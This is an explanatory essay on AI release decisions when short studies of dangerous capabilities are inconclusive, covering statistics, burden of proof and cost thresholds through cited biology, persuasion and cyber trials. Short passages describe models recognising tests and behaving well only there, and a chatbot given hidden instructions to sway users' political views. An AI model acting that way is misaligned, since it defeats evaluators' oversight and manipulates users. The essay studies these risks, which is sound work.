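# Deciding what to do about AI risk when short studies can neither confirm nor rule out harm

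## The decision that an unresolved risk leaves open

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Governments and independent researchers also test them. Many of these tests are inconclusive, meaning the results are consistent with both no harm and harm large enough to matter. Someone must still decide whether people may use the model, and on what terms. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and pollution have long faced the same kind of decision, and most of the tools for thinking about it come from statistics, economics and law.

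In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company plans to release a new model next Monday. Over the past eight weeks, its researchers gave 120 people with no laboratory training a set of biology tasks that would also matter to someone making a pathogen. Half used a late version of the model, and half used only internet search. Nine of the 60 people with the model finished the tasks (15%), compared with six of the 60 without it (10%). This difference of 5 percentage points is the model's measured uplift, the amount by which access to an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task. Before the trial, the company had decided that an uplift of 15 percentage points would worry it. With so few participants, the true uplift could plausibly be zero or 15 points, and the release is still planned for Monday.

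### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to a danger they could have reduced.

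The report's first edition (January 2025), which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes at length, warned that measures taken early might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", which is mostly a risk of wasted effort. The 2026 edition adds that a poor rule may do damage and may persist. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) places more emphasis on the risk of waiting, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

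The dilemma between acting early and waiting is sharper for some decisions than for others, because it depends on how hard a mistake is to undo. Acting early does harm to the extent that a bad rule stays in force after everyone can see that it is bad, while waiting does harm to the extent that the damage is permanent or the means of preventing it take a long time to build. A company that holds a model back can release it the next day, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can never recall them.

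### Why the investigations are short

For some years companies could often answer the question about biology quickly by using benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that researchers can rerun on every new model. As long as models scored below human experts, the low score was a reason to think them harmless. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that this no longer works because models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score does not show that a novice with the model could do the work at a laboratory bench. Finding that out takes a trial with people. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during one eight-week biology trial, which also required the full attention of a four-person team for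 over a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, in the same range as a leading benchmark, and METR sees the shortage of people able to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than the money.

Rapid changes in AI models also cause problems during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who gets the AI. A provider can change a model partway through a study without telling anyone. One interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that the same public model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. Repeating a trial with a successor model requires new participants. The studies are often small too, with a median of 110 participants across the 16 that came up in the interviews.

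Outside evaluators have even less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they generally get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two of the best-known evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers decide whether to grant access at all, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), independent organizations have only rarely had it more than a few weeks before a launch. Most have never seen a developer's live internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports, for example, that evaluators investigating an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

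More time would help with most of this, but not all of it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 recent studies of whether AI systems could escape human control. They judged the danger "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability. Their paper appeared in October 2026 but covers systems available up to mid-2025, so the models it describes were already out of date. They also point to a limit that is harder to overcome, because responsible researchers may be unwilling to run a test of the most dangerous abilities that is realistic enough to be convincing.

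### The terms of the decision

A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually calculate it by a method that includes the true value in about 95 studies out of 100. The 95% interval for the company's trial runs from roughly minus 7 to plus 17 percentage points. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and the 15 points that worried the company.

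*Power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. "Detects" normally means that the confidence interval excludes zero. If the model raised success from 10% to 25%, a trial with 60 people in each group would detect the effect a little under 60% of the time. If the true uplift were 10 percentage points, the chance would be about one in three.

A *prior probability* is how likely someone thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the data, and a *posterior probability* is how likely they should think it afterwards. Suppose the company's specialists began with a 20% chance that the model lifts success from 10% to 25% and an 80% chance that it makes no difference, ignoring everything in between. The company's results are nearly three times as probable if the model makes no difference, a ratio called the *likelihood ratio*. The specialists' 20% should therefore fall to about 8%.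 A colleague who began at 50% should end at about 26%, so they would still disagree even though both had read the trial correctly.

A *false alarm* is the mistake of treating a harmless system as dangerous, as when the company shelves a model that would not have helped attackers. A *missed harm* is the opposite mistake, as when the company releases a model that does help attackers after concluding that it doesn't. Charnock and colleagues, who use the terms false positive and false negative, argue that giving evaluators more time and deeper access can reduce both. With a study of fixed size, however, guarding against one makes the other more common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict threshold for new claims about what AI causes. Where no effect exists, only one study in 200 would wrongly find one, instead of the usual one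 in 20. In the company's trial, that threshold would cut the chance of detecting a 15-point uplift from just under 60% to about 25%. The threshold is a sensible way to keep false findings out of the scientific literature, but a company that used it to decide on releases would miss most uplifts of the size it fears.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing does not suit these studies, because nobody currently uses them to make a "go/no-go" decision, and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. This has some merit as advice on designing research, since a description of where the model helped can show which safeguard to build. But a company deciding whether to release a model still has to turn that description into a yes or no by the release date.

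Calculating the *expected loss* of each choice is one way to reach that answer. A choice's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For instance, an 8% chance of doing $500 million of harm has an expected loss of $40 million. Delay has an expected loss too, because there is a 92% chance that the company's customers would be going without a harmless product.

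### Burden, standard and default

People who disagree about unresolved risks tend to confuse three things that a rule has to settle separately. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The *default* is what is allowed or forbidden while the matter is unsettled.

A law could bar the company from releasing its model until it shows that the chance of a large uplift is below 5%. This puts the burden of proof on the company, sets the standard at a 95% probability of safety, and makes prohibition the default. The specialists' posterior of 8% would keep the model off the market. Another law could let the company release the model unless a regulator shows that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. The burden would then be on the regulator, the standard would be a probability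 of danger above 50%, and the default would be permission, so the model could go on sale at the same 8%. Lawmakers have written both kinds of rules for drugs and chemicals.

The three elements can change separately, though they are easy to mistake for one because these two laws differ in all three. If the first law required a chance below 10% instead of 5%, the company could release the model on Monday, but it would still carry the burden of proof and the default would still be prohibition. A law could also let the company sell the model for six months while it gathers evidence, then order it to withdraw the model if it had not shown that the model was safe. The default would then be permission, but the company would still carry the burden of proof.

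AI companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk commit to determining whether those risks are acceptable, and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. They must also report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Act, before putting a model on the market, but they don't commit to waiting for its approval. The Code can fairly be described as placing the burden on developers, although they also specify the criteria for acceptable risk and so have a large part in setting the standard they must meet.

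A single standard of evidence for every risk is also less neutral than it looks. Uuk and colleagues observe that loss of control involves a longer and more complicated chain of causes than most dangers, so the evidence for it may look immature even when the danger is comparable. They want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk. But a flexible standard is easier than a fixed one to bend toward demanding too much or too little evidence.

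### The choices available on Monday

The company, or a regulator with power over it, has five courses open:

1. Permit the release as planned.
2. Forbid it, with no plan to look at the question again.
3. Permit it with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces a risk at some cost, and here it might be a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens.
4. Study first, and hold the model back until a better trial is complete.
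5. Decide provisionally: release or restrict the model for now, go on studying it, and fix a date for deciding again.

The third option ranges from a light filter to access for only a few hundred approved laboratories. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers took some version of it in 2025, when testing could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The fourth would take time. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a 15-point uplift, the company would need about 200 participants instead of 120, and by the time it had recruited them and run the trial, it might well have a newer model to assess. The fifth works only if the company can change course later. METR proposes something close to it, with in-depth trials perhaps twice a year while releases continue, and companies tightening their safeguards if a trial finds a danger. METR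 limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse.

"Wait for the evidence" is missing from the list because it leaves open what to do in the meantime. An opponent of regulation who says it usually means that the company should be free to release the model until someone demonstrates harm, while a critic of the company can use the same words to mean that the model should be withheld until someone demonstrates safety. Each has chosen a default, but the appeal to evidence makes that choice hard to see. The default matters more the longer the evidence takes. If no responsible researcher would run a convincing test, as Uuk and colleagues fear for the most dangerous abilities, the default could apply indefinitely.

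## What a short, inconclusive study does and does not show

The eight-week biology trial that METR describes is a real counterpart to the hypothetical company's study, and it was also inconclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers decided before the trial began to judge it by how many people finished all three tasks in a core sequence that resembles the work of producing a virus.

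Four of the 77 people with AI finished the sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing 5.2 by 6.6 gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, meaning that people with AI succeeded about four-fifths as often. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

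### Why 153 participants were too few

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants without AI and 40.4% of those with it would succeed. At those rates, about 45 participants would have succeeded and the trial would have had 90% power, but only nine did. When success is rare, power depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

The researchers calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an *odds ratio* of 2, based on the 6.6% success rate observed in the group without AI. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds here would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%, and nearly two out of three trials like this one would miss an effect of that size. The power was 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise success to about 17%.

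Statisticians often distrust power calculations done after a study, because many use the effect the study found and so only restate its result. Hong and colleagues took only the baseline from their data and chose the effect sizes separately, so this objection doesn't apply to their calculation.

In a companion study, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. A study's planned power can therefore be badly wrong, so anyone relying on an inconclusive result should look for the power the study ended with. The trial would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds at this baseline.

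The trial left the effect of AI very uncertain, but it showed fairly clearly that few novices could do the work in the 156 hours they had, with or without the AI of mid-2025. The experts' forecasts implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would finish, but only four did. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 2% to 13%. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

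### Signs of a smaller benefit

Besides the nine successes, the study reported results on individual tasks. On one task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Leaving people out after random assignment can also undo the balance it created between the groups.

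Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the other group had completed the step. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people move from each step to the next, so a few who started well could put their group ahead at every later step.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that uses results on each task to improve the estimates for the others. The model estimates that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AI at least doubled success is roughly one in eight.

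The pooled estimate deserves more weight than the nine successes alone because it uses much more data. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies on AI's effect on one task being some guide to its effect on another. Most of the successes came from easier tasks, while someone trying to cause harm would have to complete the hard ones too.

### How far the trial should move an estimate

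Someone who had to decide about a mid-2025 model could use the core result to update a prior probability, as the company's specialists did. Suppose AI either made no difference or doubled the success rate. Nobody knows the true rate at which novices succeed without AI, so one simple method is to assume, for each possibility, the rate that best fits the results. That rate is 5.9% if AI made no difference, and 3.9% if AI doubled it to 7.8%. The results are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference, which is modest evidence against doubling. A 30% prior for doubling should fall to about 14%, and a 20% prior to about 9%.

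The same calculation for other sizes of effect shows where the trial is informative:

| If the alternative is that AI multiplied success by | Likelihood ratio in favour of "no difference" | A 20% prior falls to | A 30% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 to 1 | 15% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.2 to 1 | 3% | 6% |

The trial should substantially reduce concern that AI tripled success, but it provides almost no evidence for or against a 40% boost.

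These figures involve two simplifications. The first is choosing the best-fitting baseline after seeing the data, which makes both hypotheses fit better than they should. A stricter method averages over every possible baseline, treating each as equally likely beforehand. This raises the ratio for doubling from 2.6 to about 3.9, so an initial estimate of 30% falls to 10%, and one of 20% falls to 6%. The second is that both methods ignore the results on the separate tasks. Those results point to some benefit, so a person who counted them should lower their estimate by less. A 9% chance of doubling may be tolerable for one kind of harm and far too high for another, so these estimates alone don't settle what to do about the model.

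### Testing for an effect and testing against a limit

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to find out whether people with AI do *better*. In this kind of test, researchers assume that AI makes no difference and check whether the data contradict that assumption. If the data don't contradict it, that doesn't show the assumption is true, because almost any study that was small enough would give the same result. A company could therefore get a reassuring headline by testing only ten people.

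To show that a model is acceptably safe, the company has to reverse the usual test. It sets a limit in advance on the uplift it could accept, assumes the true uplift is at least that large, and looks for data that contradict this assumption. In practice, researchers check whether the upper end of the confidence interval falls below the limit. Drug researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new medicine is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. A small study nearly always fails the reversed test because its confidence interval is wide. A company that wants to release a product therefore has a reason to run a larger study, rather than the smaller one that would help it pass the ordinary test.

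The hypothetical company's trial fails the test because its interval extends to 17 percentage points, above the limit of 15. The trial by Hong and colleagues would pass, because the 95% interval for the difference between its two groups runs from about minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points. But it would fail if the limit were a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. The same nine successes could therefore be used to announce that the model had met its safety limit or that it had not, depending on whether the limit was set as a difference or a ratio.

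This happens because only about 7% of people succeeded without help, so AI could double the success rate while adding only 7 percentage points. A limit in percentage points also becomes easier to meet as the task gets harder. If the task had been too hard for anyone in either group to finish, the interval would have run from about minus 5 to plus 5 points, and the model would have passed easily. A developer that chooses both the task and the limit can therefore make a model look safe without falsifying anything. A regulator using such a test should fix the limit, the scale and the difficulty of the task before anyone sees the data.

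### A short study that narrowed its question

Some short studies give a much clearer answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined the fear that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change what users believe. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they randomly assigned users to keep the normal version or get one with hidden instructions. The altered chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. At the end, some of the people who had used the normal version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

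Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's views ordinarily vary), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Velez and colleagues could barely distinguish the hidden effect from zero, but they could say with some confidence that it was small. If a limit were set anywhere above 0.07, the trial would show that the effect was below it. Hong and colleagues could not distinguish their effect from zero, but it might have been large.

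Both trials lasted eight weeks, so the difference came from their design. The main persuasion result rests on 2,566 people who completed the final survey. Each of them supplied a useful measurement, because opinions can change by small amounts. In the biology trial, the only information from 144 of the 153 participants was that they had not finished. Velez and colleagues also recorded each person's view before the persuasion trial, which makes a small change easier to detect.

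The open conversation also showed that these participants could change their minds and that the survey would detect the change. In a separate check, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction about social media and paid people to discuss that subject. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, so the method could persuade people when the subject came up. The biology trial had no comparable group, such as novices with an expert tutor, so nobody can tell whether eight weeks was long enough for even very good help to show in the final result.

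The result from Velez and colleagues is narrower than their paper's title suggests. When they recast one survey question as a hypothetical vote, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with an interval from minus 1.6 to plus 3.7. A shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections, so the trial is inconclusive for anyone concerned about a close vote.

Exposure was also low. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users toward economic subjects. This partly reflects how people use chatbots, since they rarely talk to them about politics. But a company willing to be less discreet, or to retrain its model instead of only changing the instructions, might achieve more. Velez and colleagues acknowledge both points.

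### Rare harms and slow harms

Even a well-designed short study can miss rare harms. Suppose a company runs a model through 300 test conversations and sees no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 300 conversations would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit. In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

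After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that handles a million conversations a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million tests without a failure. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it places no limit on how often an attacker could succeed by trying hundreds of phrasings.

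Short studies of people can also miss rare harms because they have relatively few participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. If chatbots caused a severe mental health crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, a study this size would have less than a 10% chance of including a single case. If a case did occur, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had caused it, since such crises also happen to people who don't use chatbots.

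The trial measured loneliness, which is common enough to study in a group of that size but may develop slowly. It randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier at the end, but they chose how much time to spend, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots made people lonelier or lonelier people used chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show how lonely people would have been after four weeks without one.

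Four weeks may be too short to see people lose touch with friends. A longer study would help, but repeated measurements within a short one might help too, because a harm that is building up should grow from week to week. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income in seven surveys during their trial and found no clear growth in the effect. This is some evidence against hidden persuasion building up slowly during the trial, but not over the years that people may use the same chatbot.

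### When a test understates what a model can do

A larger or longer study reduces error from chance, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. This commonly happens when the people running or taking the test fail at *elicitation*, the researchers' term for getting the best performance out of a model.

The result of a trial with human participants depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it, as METR points out. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of failing experiments. Such underuse would lead the trial to understate the danger. So would any tools that people outside the trial may spend months building to make the same model more useful.

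Some evidence, however, suggests that the models may not have been able to help much more. Participants who used AI more did no better on the task for which Hong and colleagues could check this, and people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks. Its results may therefore overstate how many novices would succeed and understate how much AI could help the more skilful ones.

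Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition has become more common. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real, but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.1% on average. They would have about a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure, and the rule of three would then give them an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate. Running 30,000 tests would make them very confident in a figure 20 times too low. To correct the error, they would need a more realistic test.

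### How long a result stays true

The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. By December 2026 the models it tested were well over a year old. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this matters. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the AI group counted as getting through a planning step that they could do entirely on a computer. In the new analysis, only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked. The others often failed because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve people then completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

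The new count changes what the trial implies about later models. Better AI advice could raise the success rate considerably if many people failed because their plans were wrong, but it might not help much if most had good plans and lacked the hands-on skill to carry them out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but they have not run one with people in a laboratory.

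*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found large uplift on work that needs no laboratory. Novices with AI clearly outperformed novices with only the internet, and in some cases outperformed experts. The study was small. Ten people answered most of the written questions over two months, and another 47, who had some scientific training, typically did one programming task each. It leaves open whether the advantage would carry over to laboratory work, where the people in the earlier trial struggled.

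Computer security offers a clearer example of a result going out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never managed to break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A regulator who had tested only the July model could have truthfully reported that it could not break into the network, but within four months that report would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI was selling.

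Some of the contrast may come from elicitation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's own caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. The test conditions also favoured all the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. These conditions limit what the successes imply about attacks on real companies, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, so they don't explain why it failed and its successors did not.

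A result can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. AISI had earlier retested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview using a newer version released under the same name, which solved a simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The institute has also estimated how quickly models are improving at security tasks, based on the length of task they can complete reliably, measured by how long it takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow by about 30% during an eight-week trial and would more than double in the six months that Hong and colleagues took to publish, though abilities in biology may not grow at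 the same pace.

An old trial can still inform a decision about a new model, but it should count for less. Suppose the specialist whose estimate went from 20% to 9% now has to assess a model from late 2026. They think it is equally likely that the new model resembles the old ones or that it is so different that the trial is irrelevant, in which case they would return to 20%. Their estimate should be about 14%, halfway between 9% and 20%, and higher if they think newer models are more likely to help in the first place. Evidence of danger usually lasts longer than evidence of safety, because new models seldom lose abilities that earlier ones had. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can break into a hardened network will probably hold for most of the leading models that follow it, but its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do so applies only to that model.

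## How likely harm must be before acting pays

Whether a 14% chance of harm justifies a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent. Call the cost *c*. If the harm is real, it causes a loss *L*, and the safeguard prevents a share *e* of that loss, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). If the harm has a probability *p* of being real, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It therefore pays when

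*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*e* × *L*).

The fraction on the right is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which the safeguard is worth its cost.

Suppose the company could limit its model's biology features to approved laboratories, but would lose $10 million in sales. If the model doubles a novice's chance of success, an unrestricted release would do $100 million of harm on average, and the restriction would prevent all of it. The restriction is worth the lost sales if the probability that the model has this effect is above 10% ($10 million / $100 million).

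After the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, two specialists lowered their estimates from 30% and 20% to 14% and 9%. The restriction costs $10 million, so the company should impose it if it accepts the first specialist's estimate, which implies a preventable expected loss of $14 million, but not if it accepts the second's, which implies only $9 million. The trial found no statistically significant effect and more than halved the first specialist's estimate, but that estimate is still high enough to justify the restriction.

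Medicine uses the same reasoning to choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, a problem that Pauker and Kassirer formalized in 1975. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the probability of illness above which treatment is better. This threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. For the company, an unnecessary restriction wastes $10 million and a necessary one saves $90 million after its own cost, so the threshold is again 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

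### Close calls and cheap safeguards

The specialists disagree about the restriction only because they started from different priors. The trial's results were 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference, so anyone who initially put the probability of harm above about 22% should still favour the restriction, and anyone who started lower should oppose it. The stricter method of calculating the likelihood ratio, which gave 3.9, raises that cutoff to about 30%, almost exactly where the first specialist started. A mistake this close to the threshold is not very expensive. Leaving out the restriction costs an extra $4 million on average if 14% is the right estimate, while imposing it wastes $1 million if 9% is right.

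A cheaper safeguard may make the disagreement irrelevant. Suppose a filter on dangerous questions costs $1 million and prevents half the harm. Its threshold is $1 million / (0.5 × $100 million), or 2%, so both specialists should want it, and both should prefer it to the restriction. If the probability of harm is 14%, the total expected loss to the company and the public is $8 million with the filter (the $1 million cost plus half of $14 million) and $10 million with the restriction. The restriction is better only above 18%, where preventing the other half of the harm is worth the extra $9 million. A complete ban that cost $40 million would need a probability above 40% just to be better than doing nothing.

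Evidence too weak to justify a ban can be more than strong enough to justify a filter. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that we can't judge whether precaution is justified until we specify the measure, because each measure has different consequences if it turns out to be mistaken. He also rejects the view that regulators can ignore every risk below some fixed probability. Whether a 1% risk is small enough to ignore depends on the size of the loss and how much must be given up to prevent it.

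The other two quantities can also be disputed. If half the people who would misuse the model could switch to a rival's, the restriction would prevent only half the harm. Its threshold would rise to 20%, and neither specialist should support it. The size of the loss also depends on whose losses count. A company that expected to bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, would put *L* at $20 million and its threshold at 50%. Kaivanto's model covers the costs to everyone, including future generations. A company may reason correctly about its own costs and still release an AI model that a regulator using the same evidence would restrict.

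### Why the 5% convention does not settle the choice

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. This 5% is not a probability of harm, so it isn't comparable with an action threshold. It also doesn't reflect how bad either kind of mistake would be.

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. According to a statistics textbook of the time that he quoted, the customary significance levels,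 including 5%, had no firm theoretical justification.

Manski notes that researchers typically accept a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect and a 10–20% chance of missing a real one, and that statistical theory gives no reason for this imbalance. It is easier to defend in drug trials, where a strict test protects patients from useless medicines, than in trials of uplift, where it protects the developer. A safety trial designed this way is allowed a chance of missing a real harm two to four times as high as its chance of raising a false alarm, though a missed harm may do far more damage.

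One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 14% means accepting the hypothesis that 14% is correct. This reply is weak, since a scientist can report a likelihood ratio or a range and leave readers to supply their own priors and judgments of how bad each error would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics about Rudner's argument but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

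Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. *Inductive risk*, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas uses studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats to show that scientists run this risk long before they report a conclusion. A lenient significance level makes dioxins look more dangerous than they are and leads to too much regulation, while a strict one leads to too little. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers could not detect one extra case of cancer per 100 rats. Larger studies would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

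Even counting the tumours required judgment. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times, for the original study by Dow Chemical in 1978, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They reached different totals, and in 1990 the seven pathologists settled disputed cases by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its rules. A regulator who saw only the totals could not have known how many cases were borderline.

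The biology trial required a similar judgment about who had completed one planning step, and the later recount nearly halved the number. Scientists can let decision-makers weigh the consequences, as Rudner's critics wanted, but only if they disclose choices like these and show how different choices would change the result.

Economists who study health care reached a similar conclusion about significance tests through different reasoning, as in Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). A health service has to use one treatment or another, so keeping the old one because the new one's advantage is not significant is also a choice, and it may leave patients worse off. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* gives the alternative rule, which is to choose the treatment with the highest average net benefit, meaning its health effect converted into money,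 minus its cost. The action threshold applies the same rule to a safeguard.

*Decision curve analysis* gives the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes. She should take the one that looks faster on the available data, even if the difference is not statistically significant, and perhaps record the journey time for next time. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, but not a reason to take the route that looks slower.

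Changing the significance level wouldn't fix the problem, as Gelman (2024) points out in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. Let *s* be the standard error of a measure's estimated benefit, which reflects how much chance could distort the estimate. The measure passes a significance test if the estimate exceeds some multiple of *s*, usually about 2*s*. An alternative rule is to adopt the measure if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, *C*. If prior beliefs about the benefit follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ₀, this requires an estimate above *C*(1 + *s*²/σ₀²). As a study grows, *s* approaches zero, so almost any benefit, however small, passes the significance test, while the second rule still requires the benefit to exceed *C*. No single significance level gives the same decisions as the second rule for studies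 of every size.

### Error rates suited to the disease

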